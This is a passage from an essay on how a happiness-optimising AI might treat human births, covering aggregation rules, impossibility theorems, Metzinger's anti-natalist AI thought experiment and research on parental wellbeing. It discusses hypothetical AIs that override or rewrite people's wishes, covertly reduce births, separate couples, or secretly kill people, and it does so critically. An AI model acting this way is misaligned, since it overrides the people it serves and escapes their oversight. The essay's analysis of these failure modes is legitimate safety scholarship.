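The child's prospects are the same, but the birth must now meet a higher standard. Under the average rule, if the couple would grieve without a child, the birth is an improvement as long as the child's happiness would be above 4.3. If the couple would no longer mind being childless, the child's happiness must be above 6.5, which is the current average plus the total happiness the others would lose through the birth.

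A powerful AI might be able to give a child a life at 7 or 8, so the average rule does not always count against births. However, the rule becomes less favourable to births as the AI makes people happier. Suppose the AI has raised all ten people to 10, the top of the scale. A child who also lived at 10 but reduced the others' total happiness by 0.5 would lower the average to 9.95. Once everyone is at the maximum, a birth can at best leave the average unchanged.

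If the AI counts only existing people, the child matters only through its effect on the other ten. If the child had raised their total by 1, to 61, the AI would allow the birth unless it could produce the same gain more easily. An AI that can remove a longing can probably also supply much of the joy that parents get from a child. Under the least-unhappiness rule, the birth of even a very happy child counts as a loss, because everyone suffers at some point and the rule gives no credit for the rest of the child's life.

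Whether "every human is happy" is true depends on the threshold the designers choose for happiness. At a threshold of 4, all three outcomes satisfy the rule. At 5.5, the child falls below it, and so do the couple if each bears half of their grief, so removing the longing is the only outcome that leaves everyone above it.

The average rule's result also depends on whose happiness goes into the average. Tarsney and Thomas point out that people whom the choice does not affect, including people who died long ago, can change how the rule ranks two outcomes. Suppose the AI also counts a hundred earlier members of the community, whose lives were at 3. The average is then 3.28 if the child is born and 3.27 if the AI removes the longing, so it allows the birth. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when such a background population is large enough, the average rule ranks choices much like a rule that favors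 adding any life better than the background average. Few programmers would expect it, but an AI that averaged over everyone in history would allow many births that it would otherwise prevent, because most of those people probably had harder lives than people today.

### How the total rule goes wrong

Under the total rule, the AI protects the couple's wish for a child only because a child adds to the total. Suppose instead that they do not want one, and that forcing them to have one would cause a loss of 3 units of happiness across the community. The total would still be higher with the child (62) than without (60), so the AI would override their refusal. Making them want a child would bring the total back up to 64.5. A happiness optimiser that could change people's wishes would therefore remove the longing for children under some rules and create it under the total rule.

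*Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, explains that on the total view, having a happy child is good in itself, apart from any pleasure it gives to others. The further the child's life is above a neutral one, the better. So the AI has a reason to add people as long as each new person adds more happiness than everyone else loses.

This leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that, if only the total matters, enough extra people can make up for any loss in quality of life. Aliman and Kester compare a population of about ten billion people who live very well with one of about ten thousand billion people whose lives are barely acceptable. If each person's happiness is 9 in the first population and 0.01 in the second, the totals are 90 billion and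 100 billion, so the AI would choose the second. *Future Generations* (2000) notes that classical utilitarianism can favour expanding a population even when everyone in it ends up much worse off.

Some philosophers would subtract a critical level, which Tarsney and Thomas write as *c*, from each person's happiness before adding it up. If *c* is 1, the ten thousand billion people at 0.01 count as making the world far worse, and an AI would not create them. But the child in the example adds 5 and lowers the others' total by 0.5, so any critical level above 4.5 would prevent that birth too. Designers who set *c* would be deciding how happy a child must be for the AI to allow it to exist.

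The total rule also makes people replaceable. The online essay *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* rejects total utilitarianism partly because it permits painlessly killing someone by surprise if another equally happy person is born. An optimiser would go further and look for a replacement who is easier to please. If a person who lives at happiness level 6 uses the same food and space as someone designed to live at level 8, replacing the first with the second adds 2 to the total.

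The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case, the utility monster, which gets vastly more pleasure from what it consumes than anyone else would. *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015) argues that ordinary moral systems assume people are distinct individuals with roughly equal capacities, and that moral thinking "goes haywire" without that assumption. Hibbard's scale from 0 to 1 would stop a single monster from outweighing everyone else, because no score can exceed 1, but an AI could still create a great many small beings that need few resources and each score 1. An objective limited to human happiness excludes such beings only if the AI's definition of a human excludes them.

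### What Hibbard's conditions imply for births

In 2006, Hibbard suggested averaging people's happiness so that the AI would have no motive to change the number of people. In the example, however, averaging gives the AI such a motive. His second condition, which keeps the dead in the calculation at the lowest value, can strengthen that motive.

If the dead stay in the average permanently, every birth of someone who will die must lower it in the end. Suppose ten people live at 6, on a scale where 0 is now the worst possible state, and the AI can keep them alive indefinitely. They have a child who lives at 10, the best possible state, for 80 years and then dies. The average is 6.36 during the child's life and 5.45 from then on. About 53 years after the death, the accumulated loss cancels out everything the child's life added, and the loss keeps growing.

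The weight the AI gives that loss depends on its discount factor, γ. At a γ of 0.9, the AI would allow the birth because a death 80 years away has almost no weight, but at 0.99 it would prevent the birth. Hibbard recommends a γ close to 1.

This conclusion about births is an inference that Hibbard does not draw himself, and it holds only if the average includes everyone who has ever been born. His second condition could also mean that the AI counts only the people alive when it makes a decision, and keeps counting them even if they later die. A child not yet born would then be left out of the average, so neither its happy life nor its death would affect the decision.

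Hibbard's book takes this second approach. The AI averages over the people alive when it is created and counts anyone in that group who dies as 0. Hibbard leaves out newcomers so that the AI has no motive to create people who are easier to please. In the births example, averaging happiness this way gives 5.95 if the child is born, 5.80 if the couple grieves and 6.00 if their longing is removed, so the AI would still prevent the birth.

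But the book's design has a further safeguard. The AI scores a future by showing it to a simulation of each person as they are now and asking for a rating. The couple as they are now might give a very low rating to a future in which the AI had erased their wish for a child, even if their future selves would be content. The safeguard would then remove the AI's easiest way of preventing the birth. The AI would also no longer be a happiness optimiser, because it would be maximising people's present judgement of the future rather than their happiness in it.

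Hibbard wanted newcomers to be included at some point, because an AI that served only its first generation would eventually impose outdated values on everyone else. He asks whether people today would want a world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He suggests that the people already included could decide by consensus whom to admit as human. A child would then count fully once admitted, but would not count in the decision about whether it should be born.

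The fourth condition gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. Let *k* be the weight on unhappiness, which is 1 under the ordinary total rule. The total is then 66 − 1.5*k* if the child is born and still 60 if the longing is removed. When *k* is above 4, even an AI that follows the total rule prevents the birth. As *k* grows, the AI behaves more like one that follows the least-unhappiness rule.

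In 2005 Hibbard had preferred a different rule, raising the happiness of the least happy person. In the example, the least happy person is at 5 whether the child is born or the AI denies the couple a child and each bears half the grief. If the AI removes their longing, nobody is below 6. Hibbard later found another fault in this rule. Once somebody dies and enters the calculation at 0, the minimum can never rise again, so nothing the AI does for the living improves its score. Leaving the dead out would again give the AI a motive to kill whoever is least happy. In his book he therefore returns to an average, adjusted so that an unhappy person's gain counts for more than a happy person's.

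### Making people happy and making happy people

A common objection to utilitarianism is that it would oblige people to have as many children as possible, as long as the children were more happy than miserable. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), the philosopher Jan Narveson replied that this misreads the doctrine. The classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, which he took to mean that people who exist should be as happy as possible. It does not follow that anyone should bring more people into existence.

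Narveson illustrated the mistake with the king of Fervia, an imaginary country. The king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will become part of the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thought that a couple who had a happy child to raise the general happiness would be making the same mistake. Being born does not make the child happier either, because there was no earlier state in which it was less happy.

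Much later, Narveson said the main point of this paper was that utilitarianism committed people only to making people happy, not to making happy people. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* contrasts two forms of such a principle. Under the impersonal form, people should increase happiness, while under the person-affecting form, they should do what affects people for the better. The total and average rules are impersonal, and the existing-people rule comes closer to what Narveson had in mind.

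Narveson thought people could have a duty not to have a child. He argued that a duty to relieve suffering can be broken only if somebody suffers, so a couple can break it by knowingly having a miserable child but not by having no children. Likewise, nobody breaks a duty to make people happy by failing to have a happy child. Narveson compared this with promises, which people have a duty to keep but no duty to make in large numbers.

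Philosophers call the resulting view the procreation asymmetry, and *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends it. On this view, people have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would predictably be too bad to be worth living, but the prospect of a good life gives them no moral reason to create anyone. Many people find both halves plausible when they think about couples they know. J. J. C. Smart, whom Narveson quotes, found the second half harder to accept on a larger scale. He preferred a universe with two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings, though he did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson replied that the size of a population is a matter of taste unless it affects the people in it.

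In *Adding Happy People*, the philosopher Theron Pummer rejects the asymmetry. He thinks that no defense of it has succeeded, and that people have about as much reason to settle other planets and bring about trillions of happy lives as they would have to prevent trillions of miserable ones. In a post on the blog Practical Ethics, he allows that adding people to the Earth might be bad overall because of the environmental and social harm. On his view, an AI that stopped a happy child from being born would be preventing something good, even if no existing person minded.

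Narveson's view protects the couple better than Pummer's does, as long as people are the ones applying it. In the same retrospective essay, Narveson says that by and large people should have children or not, as suits them. He could say this because he thought the point of utilitarianism was to let people do as they please as far as possible, and to impose duties only where their actions affect others. In his 1967 paper he was stricter about those effects and thought the public could forbid births that would burden it.

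A happiness optimiser leaves no choices for people to make as they please. If its designers build in Narveson's neutrality by giving the child's happiness no weight, it still decides for the couple, based on whatever else affects the score, such as the neighbours' loss of happiness. In the example, a loss of 0.5 is enough to prevent the birth once the couple no longer longs for a child.

Building in the asymmetry would make this worse, because nobody can be sure how a life will turn out. Suppose one child in a hundred would have a life at −10 and the rest would have happy lives. An AI that counted only the miserable lives would give every birth an expected value of −0.1, however happy the other ninety-nine were.

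Narveson noticed a related problem. If there were a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, parents would break it by having any child they knew would fall short of that. "And of how many people can't this be foreseen?" he asked. He took this as a strong argument against such a duty. A happiness optimiser that aimed to make everyone who exists as happy as possible and treated each shortfall as a failure could avoid failing only by preventing anyone new from existing.

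### Why no formula satisfies every condition

None of the five rules gives acceptable results about births in every case, and a better formula may not exist. Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied a set of proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to the objectives of AI systems. Each proof takes several conditions that most people would want a ranking of populations to meet, and shows that no ranking can meet them all. The simplest uses four:

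1. At least one population in which everyone lives equally well, at a very high level, is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Adding people with lives worth living, while also making everyone else better off, does not make things worse.
3. For any group of well-off people, there is some larger group of badly off people such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to live equally, at a level slightly above that of the badly off.
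4. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first lives equally well and better than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Suppose ten people at 9 are a population of the kind the first condition describes. By the second condition, raising them to 9.1 and adding a very large number of people at 0.1 makes the outcome no worse. By the third condition, moving everyone to 0.2 is also no worse if the added group was large enough. Raising everyone from there to 0.3 is better, by the fourth condition. The huge population at 0.3 must therefore be better than the original ten people at 9. But lives at 0.3 are barely worth living, so by the first condition the ten people are at least as good.

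Each rule avoids the contradiction by breaking one of the conditions. The total rule breaks the first, since it prefers the huge population. The average rule breaks the second, because adding people with modest but worthwhile lives lowers the average. Eckersley notes that the average rule also does badly in a more elaborate theorem by Arrhenius. One conclusion to avoid in that theorem is that adding a few tortured people could be better than adding many people with good lives. The average rule can lead to this conclusion. If ten people have a happiness level of 6, adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to 1.45, while adding one person at −10 lowers it only to 4.55. The least-unhappiness rule breaks the fourth condition, because it ranks two populations without suffering as equal even when everyone in one of them is much happier.

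Eckersley shows why having an AI mix the total and average rules does not help. Suppose its score is the total plus ten times the average. For ten people at 6, each part contributes 60. For a million people at 1, the total contributes a million and the average contributes ten, so the average barely affects the score. Designers also cannot avoid the problem by having the AI learn its objective from people's choices. If people's judgements about particular cases follow all four conditions, those judgements form a cycle, and any single ranking the AI learns from them must contradict some of them. Eckersley adds that learning only from people who already exist may favour them over people born later, which economists call a dictatorship of the present.

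He thinks this problem also arises in systems short of superintelligence. A system that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests already makes trade-offs, at least implicitly, between how long patients live, how well they live and whether they can have children.

His remedy is to make the AI uncertain about its objective. The AI could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank. At least two comparisons in the cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it. Alternatively, the AI could assign each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking breaks at least one condition in a cycle of *n* steps, so at least one condition must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken. For the four conditions above, that probability is at least 25 percent.

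In the births example, an AI that considered the total and average rules equally likely to be right would have no clear answer. Eckersley suggests that such an AI could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask people. If it asked the couple, their wish for a child would decide the matter. He also considers letting it choose at random, in which case some couples would have children and others would not. Eckersley conjectures, but has not proved, that powerful AIs that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain ones will not unless others threaten many of the goals these AIs consider possible.

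Aliman and Kester argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to rankings that account for the mental states of the people making them. In their view, the theorem assumes a detached observer who compares finished worlds, whereas people judge a policy partly by how it would bring a world about and how they feel about that now. In their example, people in a very large population with barely acceptable lives might find it repugnant to move to a small population of very happy people, because most of them would have to die out or be killed. People in the small population might find the opposite change just as repugnant.

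This is a good description of how people think about births. Most people comparing a world of ten happy people with a world of nine would ask what happened to the tenth. But it addresses a different question from the theorem. Arrhenius proved that no single ranking of populations meets all his conditions, and Aliman and Kester avoid the contradiction by letting the ranking vary with who is judging and where they start. If one group of people accepted all four conditions for changes they could bring about peacefully, their judgements would still form a cycle.

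The philosopher Simon Knutsson doubts the conditions themselves. He argues that many supposed paradoxes of population ethics depend on particular assumptions and on intuitions that not everyone shares. Someone who does not find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant can give up the first condition. Eckersley accepts that philosophers can do this, but thinks it would be irresponsible to build one such choice into a powerful AI while people disagree so much about which condition to give up.

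Aliman and Kester's proposal has a practical advantage over the five rules, because the couple's present horror at losing their wish for a child would count against removing it. But the proposal would still depend on what people knew. In one of their own examples, an AI told to make all people flourish secretly commits genocide until the few people left in later generations, who don't know about it, all flourish. Aliman and Kester want people to judge simulations of possible policies before an AI adopts them. This would help only if the simulations showed how the AI would reduce the population, as well as how happy the remaining people would be.

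## How births might be stopped, and the argument that ending them would be kind

An AI whose aggregation rule counts against births would do better if people had fewer children without feeling that anyone had stopped them. It would have little reason to forbid births, since a ban would make people miserable and take resources to enforce. Births could decline gradually, without the AI refusing anyone a child. If couples have one child on average, each generation is half the size of the one before, so after ten generations, or three centuries at thirty years each, a generation is about a thousandth of the original size.

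### Fewer children without a ban

Persuasion is the most open way to stop births. An AI that advises billions of people could mention the expense and the lost sleep whenever someone asked about having a baby, and everything it said could be true. People could still hear the case and argue with it. They would have less to argue with if the AI offered artificial partners and children instead. A companion that is always patient and interested can make a human partner seem like hard work, and an artificial child could compete with a real one in the same way. The AI could also arrange for men and women to live apart, or remove the wish for children so that nobody would want to object.

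The Yale Review's *My AI Boyfriend* reports that China, worried about its declining birth rate, has banned AI companies from having "design goals of replacing social interaction". A happiness optimiser might comply with that wording, because its goal would be to please its users, and their seeing less of other people would only be a side effect.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Interpersonal Entanglement*, worried about artificial lovers that have no feelings of their own. He thought most men are not what most women would most prefer, and vice versa, so people could easily come to prefer made-to-order partners to each other. He imagined men and women settling opposite sides of the galaxy with their artificial companions and having nothing more to do with each other. Nobody in this scenario need be unhappy. He found it sad because he could think of nothing in human life as complicated as love between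 two people with minds of their own, and the companions would replace it with something simpler.

He preferred to nudge the behaviour or desires of both sexes, and guessed this could remove 90 percent of the needless frustration for many people. So his remedy might also change what people want, though only slightly. He admitted he could not show why his wish for humankind to stay together should bind anyone who did not share it.

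### A wish with 107 precautions

Yudkowsky illustrated the essay with a short story in which an AI imposes the separation. The AI's maker wished only for people to be happy, because he thought this wish contained all the others. He added 107 precautions, including one that the AI must never want to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. The AI grows into a superintelligence in about three hours. It concludes that men and women cannot make each other as happy as other partners could, and that it could close the gap only by tampering with their minds. It therefore sends men and women to separate places and creates new, conscious partners to suit them.

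Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes up on Mars with a young body, next to a beautiful woman created five minutes earlier. The AI has stopped his ageing, made lethal violence impossible and put him somewhere warm where food is easy to gather. It predicts that people will be considerably happier starting in about a week, but Stephen is sick with grief for his wife and daughter. When he protests, the AI answers that it can already predict all his arguments and knows how people would have wanted it programmed, but his objection is not on its list of prohibitions.

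People's wishes do have some effect through one precaution, which requires the AI to shut down when 90 percent of humans have asked for its death. It soon shuts down, but everything it has done stays in place, including the end of Stephen's marriage.

In the story, the separation ends the usual way of having children, at least for the decades before anyone can travel between the two groups. The story leaves open whether the new partners can have babies. Although the AI has nothing against births, they could collapse as a side effect of its plan to make people happier in love.

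### A society without parents

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), children are still produced, but parenthood has disappeared. The World State grows embryos in bottles, in the numbers and types that its economy needs. It makes most women sterile before they leave the bottle and drills the others in contraception. Recordings played to sleeping children teach them to like their place in society, and they grow up to find family life disgusting and "mother" an obscene word. When a young woman named Fanny feels unwell, she takes a course of hormones called a Pregnancy Substitute, which imitates some of the bodily effects of pregnancy.

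Most citizens are content, and a drug called soma relieves their bad moods. A few, such as the awkward Bernard Marx, don't fit in, and the state sends them to islands. The others don't miss having children because the state never let the wish develop. Linda, who has a baby after being stranded outside the World State, is deeply ashamed of being a mother.

Stephen grieves because he remembers his wife, but Huxley's citizens have no such memories. A system that shapes people from birth can therefore avoid the protests that shut down Yudkowsky's AI. The World State's planners want a stable population, but if they decided to fill fewer bottles each year, few citizens would feel they had lost anything.

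### Whether children make parents happier

If children reliably made people happier today, an optimiser would have a reason to protect the desire to have them. Researchers disagree about whether children have this effect, partly because their studies measure different things.

Time diaries come closest to measuring felt happiness. People go back over a recent day and rate how they felt during particular activities, a method psychologists call day reconstruction. Roeters and Gracia (2016), in *Child Care Time, Parents' Well-Being, and Gender*, used diary data on 1,699 people from the American Time Use Survey. Interactive child care felt more meaningful and less stressful than routine care, especially to fathers. Mothers found time with an adolescent particularly stressful, and fathers found time with an infant highly stressful.

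Those results compare one kind of child care with another. *In Defense of Parenthood* (Nelson, Kushlev and colleagues, 2013) combined three studies to test the common claim that parents get very little joy from looking after their children. Parents rated their lives more highly than people without children did, felt somewhat better from day to day, and got more positive feelings from child care than from other daily activities. The advantage was greatest for fathers.

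Parents are also more likely to have a partner, and people with partners tend to be happier. Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?*, using data on 5,556 people in ten countries. On a happiness scale from 0 to 10, parents averaged 6.81 and non-parents 6.18. After the researchers adjusted for country, sex, age and relationship status, the gap shrank to 0.32 and was not statistically significant. They found almost no difference in life satisfaction, but parents reported slightly more meaning in life, and this effect was stronger for women.

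The study's samples were not representative. The true difference in happiness could plausibly range from a loss of about a third of a point to a gain of nearly a whole point, so the study doesn't prove that children make no difference.

The gap in happiness between parents and other people also varies widely between countries. *Parenting and Happiness in 22 Countries*, by Glass, Simon and Andersson, used surveys from 2006 to 2008 that asked people how happy they were overall. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists the gaps found in this research, adjusted for age, work, education and whether people lived with a partner. Parents scored 1.27 points lower than other people in the United States and 0.83 lower in the United Kingdom, but 0.20 higher in Norway and 0.77 higher in Portugal.

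Glass and her co-authors found that family policies entirely explained the negative effects. They included paid leave, sick days and holidays, flexible hours and cheap child care. Monthly payments to parents helped less. The study covered only 22 countries, and those with generous leave differ from the others in many ways, so it is hard to be sure that the policies caused the difference. But the result suggests that much of the unhappiness comes from combining children with paid work. A superintelligence could easily take over the routine care and cover the expense, and parents might then be happier than people without children.

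*Parenthood in Europe* (Hudde and Jacob, 2025) compared life satisfaction with meaning among more than 43,000 people in 30 countries. According to the University of Cologne, where Hudde and Jacob work, the survey asked people how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole and whether they felt that what they did was valuable and worthwhile. Parents were more likely than childless people to find their lives worthwhile, whatever their sex, social position or country, but their life satisfaction depended on their circumstances. *Parents are not happier but have a greater sense of meaning* (Schissler, 2025) reports that mothers of low socio-economic status were less satisfied than childless women of the same status. In the Nordic countries, parents scored higher on both measures.

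Earlier findings also differed by measure. Apostolou and colleagues describe an analysis of European surveys from 1981 to 2008 in which children made no significant difference to happiness but raised life satisfaction by 0.33 to 0.41 points on a ten-point scale. In an analysis covering 94 countries, parents scored slightly lower than non-parents on both.

An optimiser that took these averages at face value would treat births differently depending on what it measured. If it measured meaning, it would encourage births almost everywhere in Europe. If it measured life satisfaction, it would encourage Nordic couples to have children and discourage many poorer women, who might want them just as much. If it measured felt happiness, Nelson and colleagues' results would lead it to favour births, while those of Apostolou and colleagues would leave it almost indifferent.

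The timing of parents' happiness also matters. *Parenthood and Women's Subjective Well-being in a Low-income, High-fertility Context* cites research by Myrskylä and Margolis in Britain and Germany, which found that parents' well-being rose on average before a birth and during the first year, then returned to its earlier level. A system with a low γ would give this early gain a lot of weight, while one with a γ close to 1 would also count the many years in which parents were no happier than before.

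Glass and colleagues counted people as parents only if they had children in the household, as did Hudde and Jacob. The widow raised her children in the house where she now lives alone, so both studies would count her as a non-parent. An AI that learned from such data would learn nothing about what her grown-up children mean to her, including the visits that make her smile.

Even solid evidence that parents are happier would not ensure that births continued, because the studies compare parents with people who live without children today, while the AI would compare having a child with the best alternative it could offer. Suppose a child really adds 0.32 points to each parent's happiness, and an artificial companion would add 0.5 but leave no time for a child. The AI would then supply the companion. It could also give people a sense of meaning in other ways, perhaps through projects that felt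 worthwhile.

Apostolou has worried that people might use his findings to argue against having children. He told Dolan (2026), in *New study suggests parenthood increases meaning in life but leaves everyday happiness largely unchanged*, that children bring intense but short-lived joy, for example when they graduate. He thought the real reward was loving people unconditionally and being loved back, which he said his study was not designed to capture. An AI that used his questionnaires as its objective would also miss this reward.

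### Metzinger's compassionate superintelligence

So far, births have fallen because an AI measured the wrong thing or added it up badly. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked whether a superintelligence without these faults might still decide that births should end. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, describes an AI that reaches this conclusion out of compassion. Anti-natalism is the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong or bad. His argument has seven premises:

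1. A superintelligence surpasses humans in every field, including moral reasoning, and humans accept its authority.
2. It is benevolent and fully respects people's interests and the values they gave it.
3. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they notice, and almost never achieve even a neutral balance over their lives.
4. Suffering is not just the reverse of happiness. It carries an urgent demand for change, along with a feeling of losing control and of the self coming apart.
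5. People already think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier. The AI infers that they value reducing suffering above increasing joy, even if they don't realise it.
6. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
7. Evolution has given living things an "existence bias", which prevents them from accepting where these facts lead.

The AI concludes that it would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist, and decides to act on this. Metzinger explains that anti-natalists generally oppose killing and want humanity to end peacefully by having no more children. He offers the scenario as a tool for thinking about what people's moral intuitions imply, not as a prediction.

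Metzinger's AI starts with a wide range of human values, including happiness, so it is not a happiness optimiser, but it ends up close to the least-unhappiness rule. Metzinger also denies that there are moral facts for the AI to discover. It only tries to make people's existing intuitions consistent and to find out what is in their best interest.

Metzinger himself doubts the third premise. He suggests that meditation, new drugs or brain technology might make people's lives worth living on balance, and that the superintelligence might help by redesigning their brains. He calls this Scenario 2. He thinks wild animals would still suffer in it. In either scenario, he expects humans to declare war on the machine.

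### Whether a bias towards existence discredits the objections

The seventh premise lets the AI disregard everyone who disagrees. Metzinger thinks people will do almost anything to go on existing, even against their own interests, because evolution selected for creatures that did. If people would cling to life whether or not it was good, their clinging to it is weak evidence that it is good. But it is no better evidence that life is bad, so the AI's case still depends on how much people suffer.

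Apostolou and colleagues asked their participants how much of their time they spent in different moods. Parents said they were happy about 51 percent of the time and unhappy about 23 percent, while non-parents said about 45 and 31 percent. If an hour of unhappiness counts as much as an hour of happiness, happiness clearly outweighs unhappiness in both groups. Unhappiness would outweigh happiness only if an unhappy hour counted more than 2.3 times as much as a happy one for parents, or more than 1.4 times as much for non-parents. So someone who gives suffering that much extra weight could accept these reports and still agree with the AI.

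The AI might reject the reports too, since they come from biased minds. It would then need another source for both the amount of suffering and the weight, and people could not check its answer against their own experience. This is a serious weakness in an argument that people should give up having children.

The bias Metzinger describes also explains only some of people's objections. A dying woman who hopes that her grandchildren will have children is not trying to prolong her own life. Evolution may have given her that hope, but it also made pain feel urgent. If an evolutionary origin discredits her hope, it is unclear why the AI should trust the urgency of pain. Metzinger could reply that pain is bad to experience, whatever its origin, while a hope is only an attitude to the future. But joy is also good to experience, whatever its origin.

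The sixth premise has a similar difficulty, because someone who never exists can neither suffer nor benefit from not existing. If, as Narveson argued, being born does not make a child happier, then not being born does not make anyone better off, so it is odd to say that never being born would be in future people's interest. Anti-natalists can avoid the problem by saying only that a world with less suffering is better.

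### Gloor's reply

*A reply to Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, by Lukas Gloor, appeared on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce suffering. Gloor shares much of Metzinger's outlook and thinks the idea of an existence bias has substantial merit, but he objects that the scenario leaves too much about the AI unspecified.

He thinks there is probably no single correct way to teach a machine ethics. Its designers must first decide what they mean by "ethics", and different people may mean different things. They could train it on examples instead, but somebody has to choose and label them. The AI also needs a rule for inferring what people value. If it goes by the choices people make, it will never conclude that they have an existence bias, because it takes those choices as the standard. If it goes by what better informed and more consistent versions of them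 would want, it has to choose among many ways of settling conflicts within a single mind.

An AI could therefore reach the anti-natalist conclusion only if its designers had built it to be capable of reaching a verdict most people vehemently reject. Gloor says people might accept the verdict if the AI could persuade them by honest argument that it followed from what they cared about. If it could not, they would have to choose between trusting how they had set up the AI and trusting their own belief that the outcome was unacceptable. Some would say the AI had only followed its creators' one-sided decisions about what people should value.

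Gloor does not say that people should always trust their own belief. Earlier generations had serious moral blind spots, and an AI that could never tell people they were wrong would not have helped them. He asks whether people would forbid the anti-natalist answer in advance, so that no AI could treat a preference for continued existence over suffering as a bias.

He also says that a view that counts only suffering and happiness leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning. This bears on Metzinger's fifth premise, which supports giving suffering extra weight. A nurse will treat a patient in agony before bringing a comfortable one a cup of tea, but she need not think that preventing agony matters more than everything else in the world put together. To justify ending all births, the extra weight must be large enough for suffering to outweigh every joy, friendship and achievement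 of everyone who would have lived. Metzinger leaves open whether his AI would give suffering absolute or only relative priority.

People also accept suffering for the sake of other things. They train for marathons, care for sick parents and have children in circumstances they know will be hard. The European parents who were less satisfied but found their lives more worthwhile may have made this kind of trade. An AI trying to make people's values consistent would have to account for those choices as well as the nurse's.

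Gloor thinks a good plan for the future should have broad support, contain comparatively little suffering and include safeguards against disaster. Universal anti-natalism would almost certainly lack broad support. He prefers something like Scenario 2, and would let people keep some discomfort if they wanted it, such as the aching muscles and fear of falling that come with climbing. He argues that those who care most about suffering gain more by preventing terrible futures than by holding out for a perfect one.

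### Whether a gentle extinction would be bad

If people stopped having children, humanity would die out in a little over a century. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible for an AI to kill all humans. Philosophers disagree much more about whether extinction would be terrible if everyone lived a full life and nobody was born to replace them.

On one view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. Narveson held that people who freely chose to have no children would wrong nobody, even if the species ended as a result. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that an act is wrong when it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody has grounds to complain if ending births does existing people no harm against their will.

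Others think the absence of future people would be an enormous loss in itself, even if the end were painless and everybody had chosen it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third ends the whole future. Some add that art, science and humour would vanish too, along with projects that take many generations to complete.

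Benatar and a few others think the world would be better without people in it. Most of them still oppose killing, and Benatar accepts extinction only if people stop having children and the last generation dies naturally. Even that might be hard on the last generation, who would grow old with no young people to look after them. He therefore allows that some further births might be justified to let the population shrink in stages. Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would lose interest in much of what they value if they knew humanity was about to end. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see little point in starting work on a cure that would take fifty years.

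A happiness optimiser could get around both problems by nursing the old itself and raising the last generation not to think about the future. This would remove much of the suffering that Narveson and Benatar worry about, but both men also assume that people make the choice themselves. An AI that convinced everyone with honest arguments might meet that condition, but one that erased the wish for children would have made the decision for them, even if it never stopped anyone from having a child.

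## Whether a happy world that people did not choose could be acceptable

If a happiness optimiser succeeded, people would be healthy, safe and sincerely content, but only because it had overruled or changed their wishes. Calling such a world acceptable could mean that it is good for the people in it, that imposing it on them was permissible, or that it is better than what would probably have happened otherwise. A world can be acceptable in one of these senses but not another. A couple who steal a baby may give it a happier childhood than its parents could have, and the child may grow up to love them, but they had no right to take it. Hardly anyone would object, though, if they had taken the baby to save it from a burning house.

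### Three theories of wellbeing

Suppose the AI moves the widow to the flat against her will and then weakens her memories of the house. Her days are pleasant, she says her life is going well, and she has no wish to go back. Whether she is better off depends on what makes a life good for the person living it, which philosophers call wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of wellbeing into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits this division to Parfit but argues for a broader one.

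Hedonists hold that the best life for a person is the happiest one. On their view, the widow is better off if the AI's forecast was right. The AI harmed her by overruling her only to the extent that it made her angry or sad, and it has since ended those feelings.

Desire theorists think the best life is the one that best fulfils a person's desires, so their answer depends on which desires count. The widow used to want to stay in her house, and now she wants to stay in the flat. If only her present desires count, she is doing well, and an AI could always get this result by giving people desires that are easy to fulfil. Parfit objected by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but makes addicts wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which they can always get. An addict would fulfil thousands of strong desires, yet few people would think the addiction had improved his life.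 He considered counting only desires about a person's life as a whole, or a large part of it. The widow's wish to grow old in her own house was one of these, and the AI frustrated it.

Many desire theorists count only what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts, since nobody gains from eating a poisonous mushroom just because they wanted it. This version supports the AI if the widow refused to move only because she didn't know how pleasant the flat would be, but it supports the widow if she would have refused anyway.

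Objective list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The list might include knowledge, friendship and autonomy as well as pleasure. The widow now has more pleasure and more company, but less autonomy and a less accurate memory of her past, so whether she is better off depends on how much each of these counts. Such a theory can also justify overriding people, since an AI that gave friendship enough weight might force company on a happy recluse.

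On most versions of all three theories, a person can be wrong about what is good for them. The theories therefore give a way to judge whether the move benefited the widow, but they do not make her refusal a limit on what the AI may do.

### Nozick's experience machine

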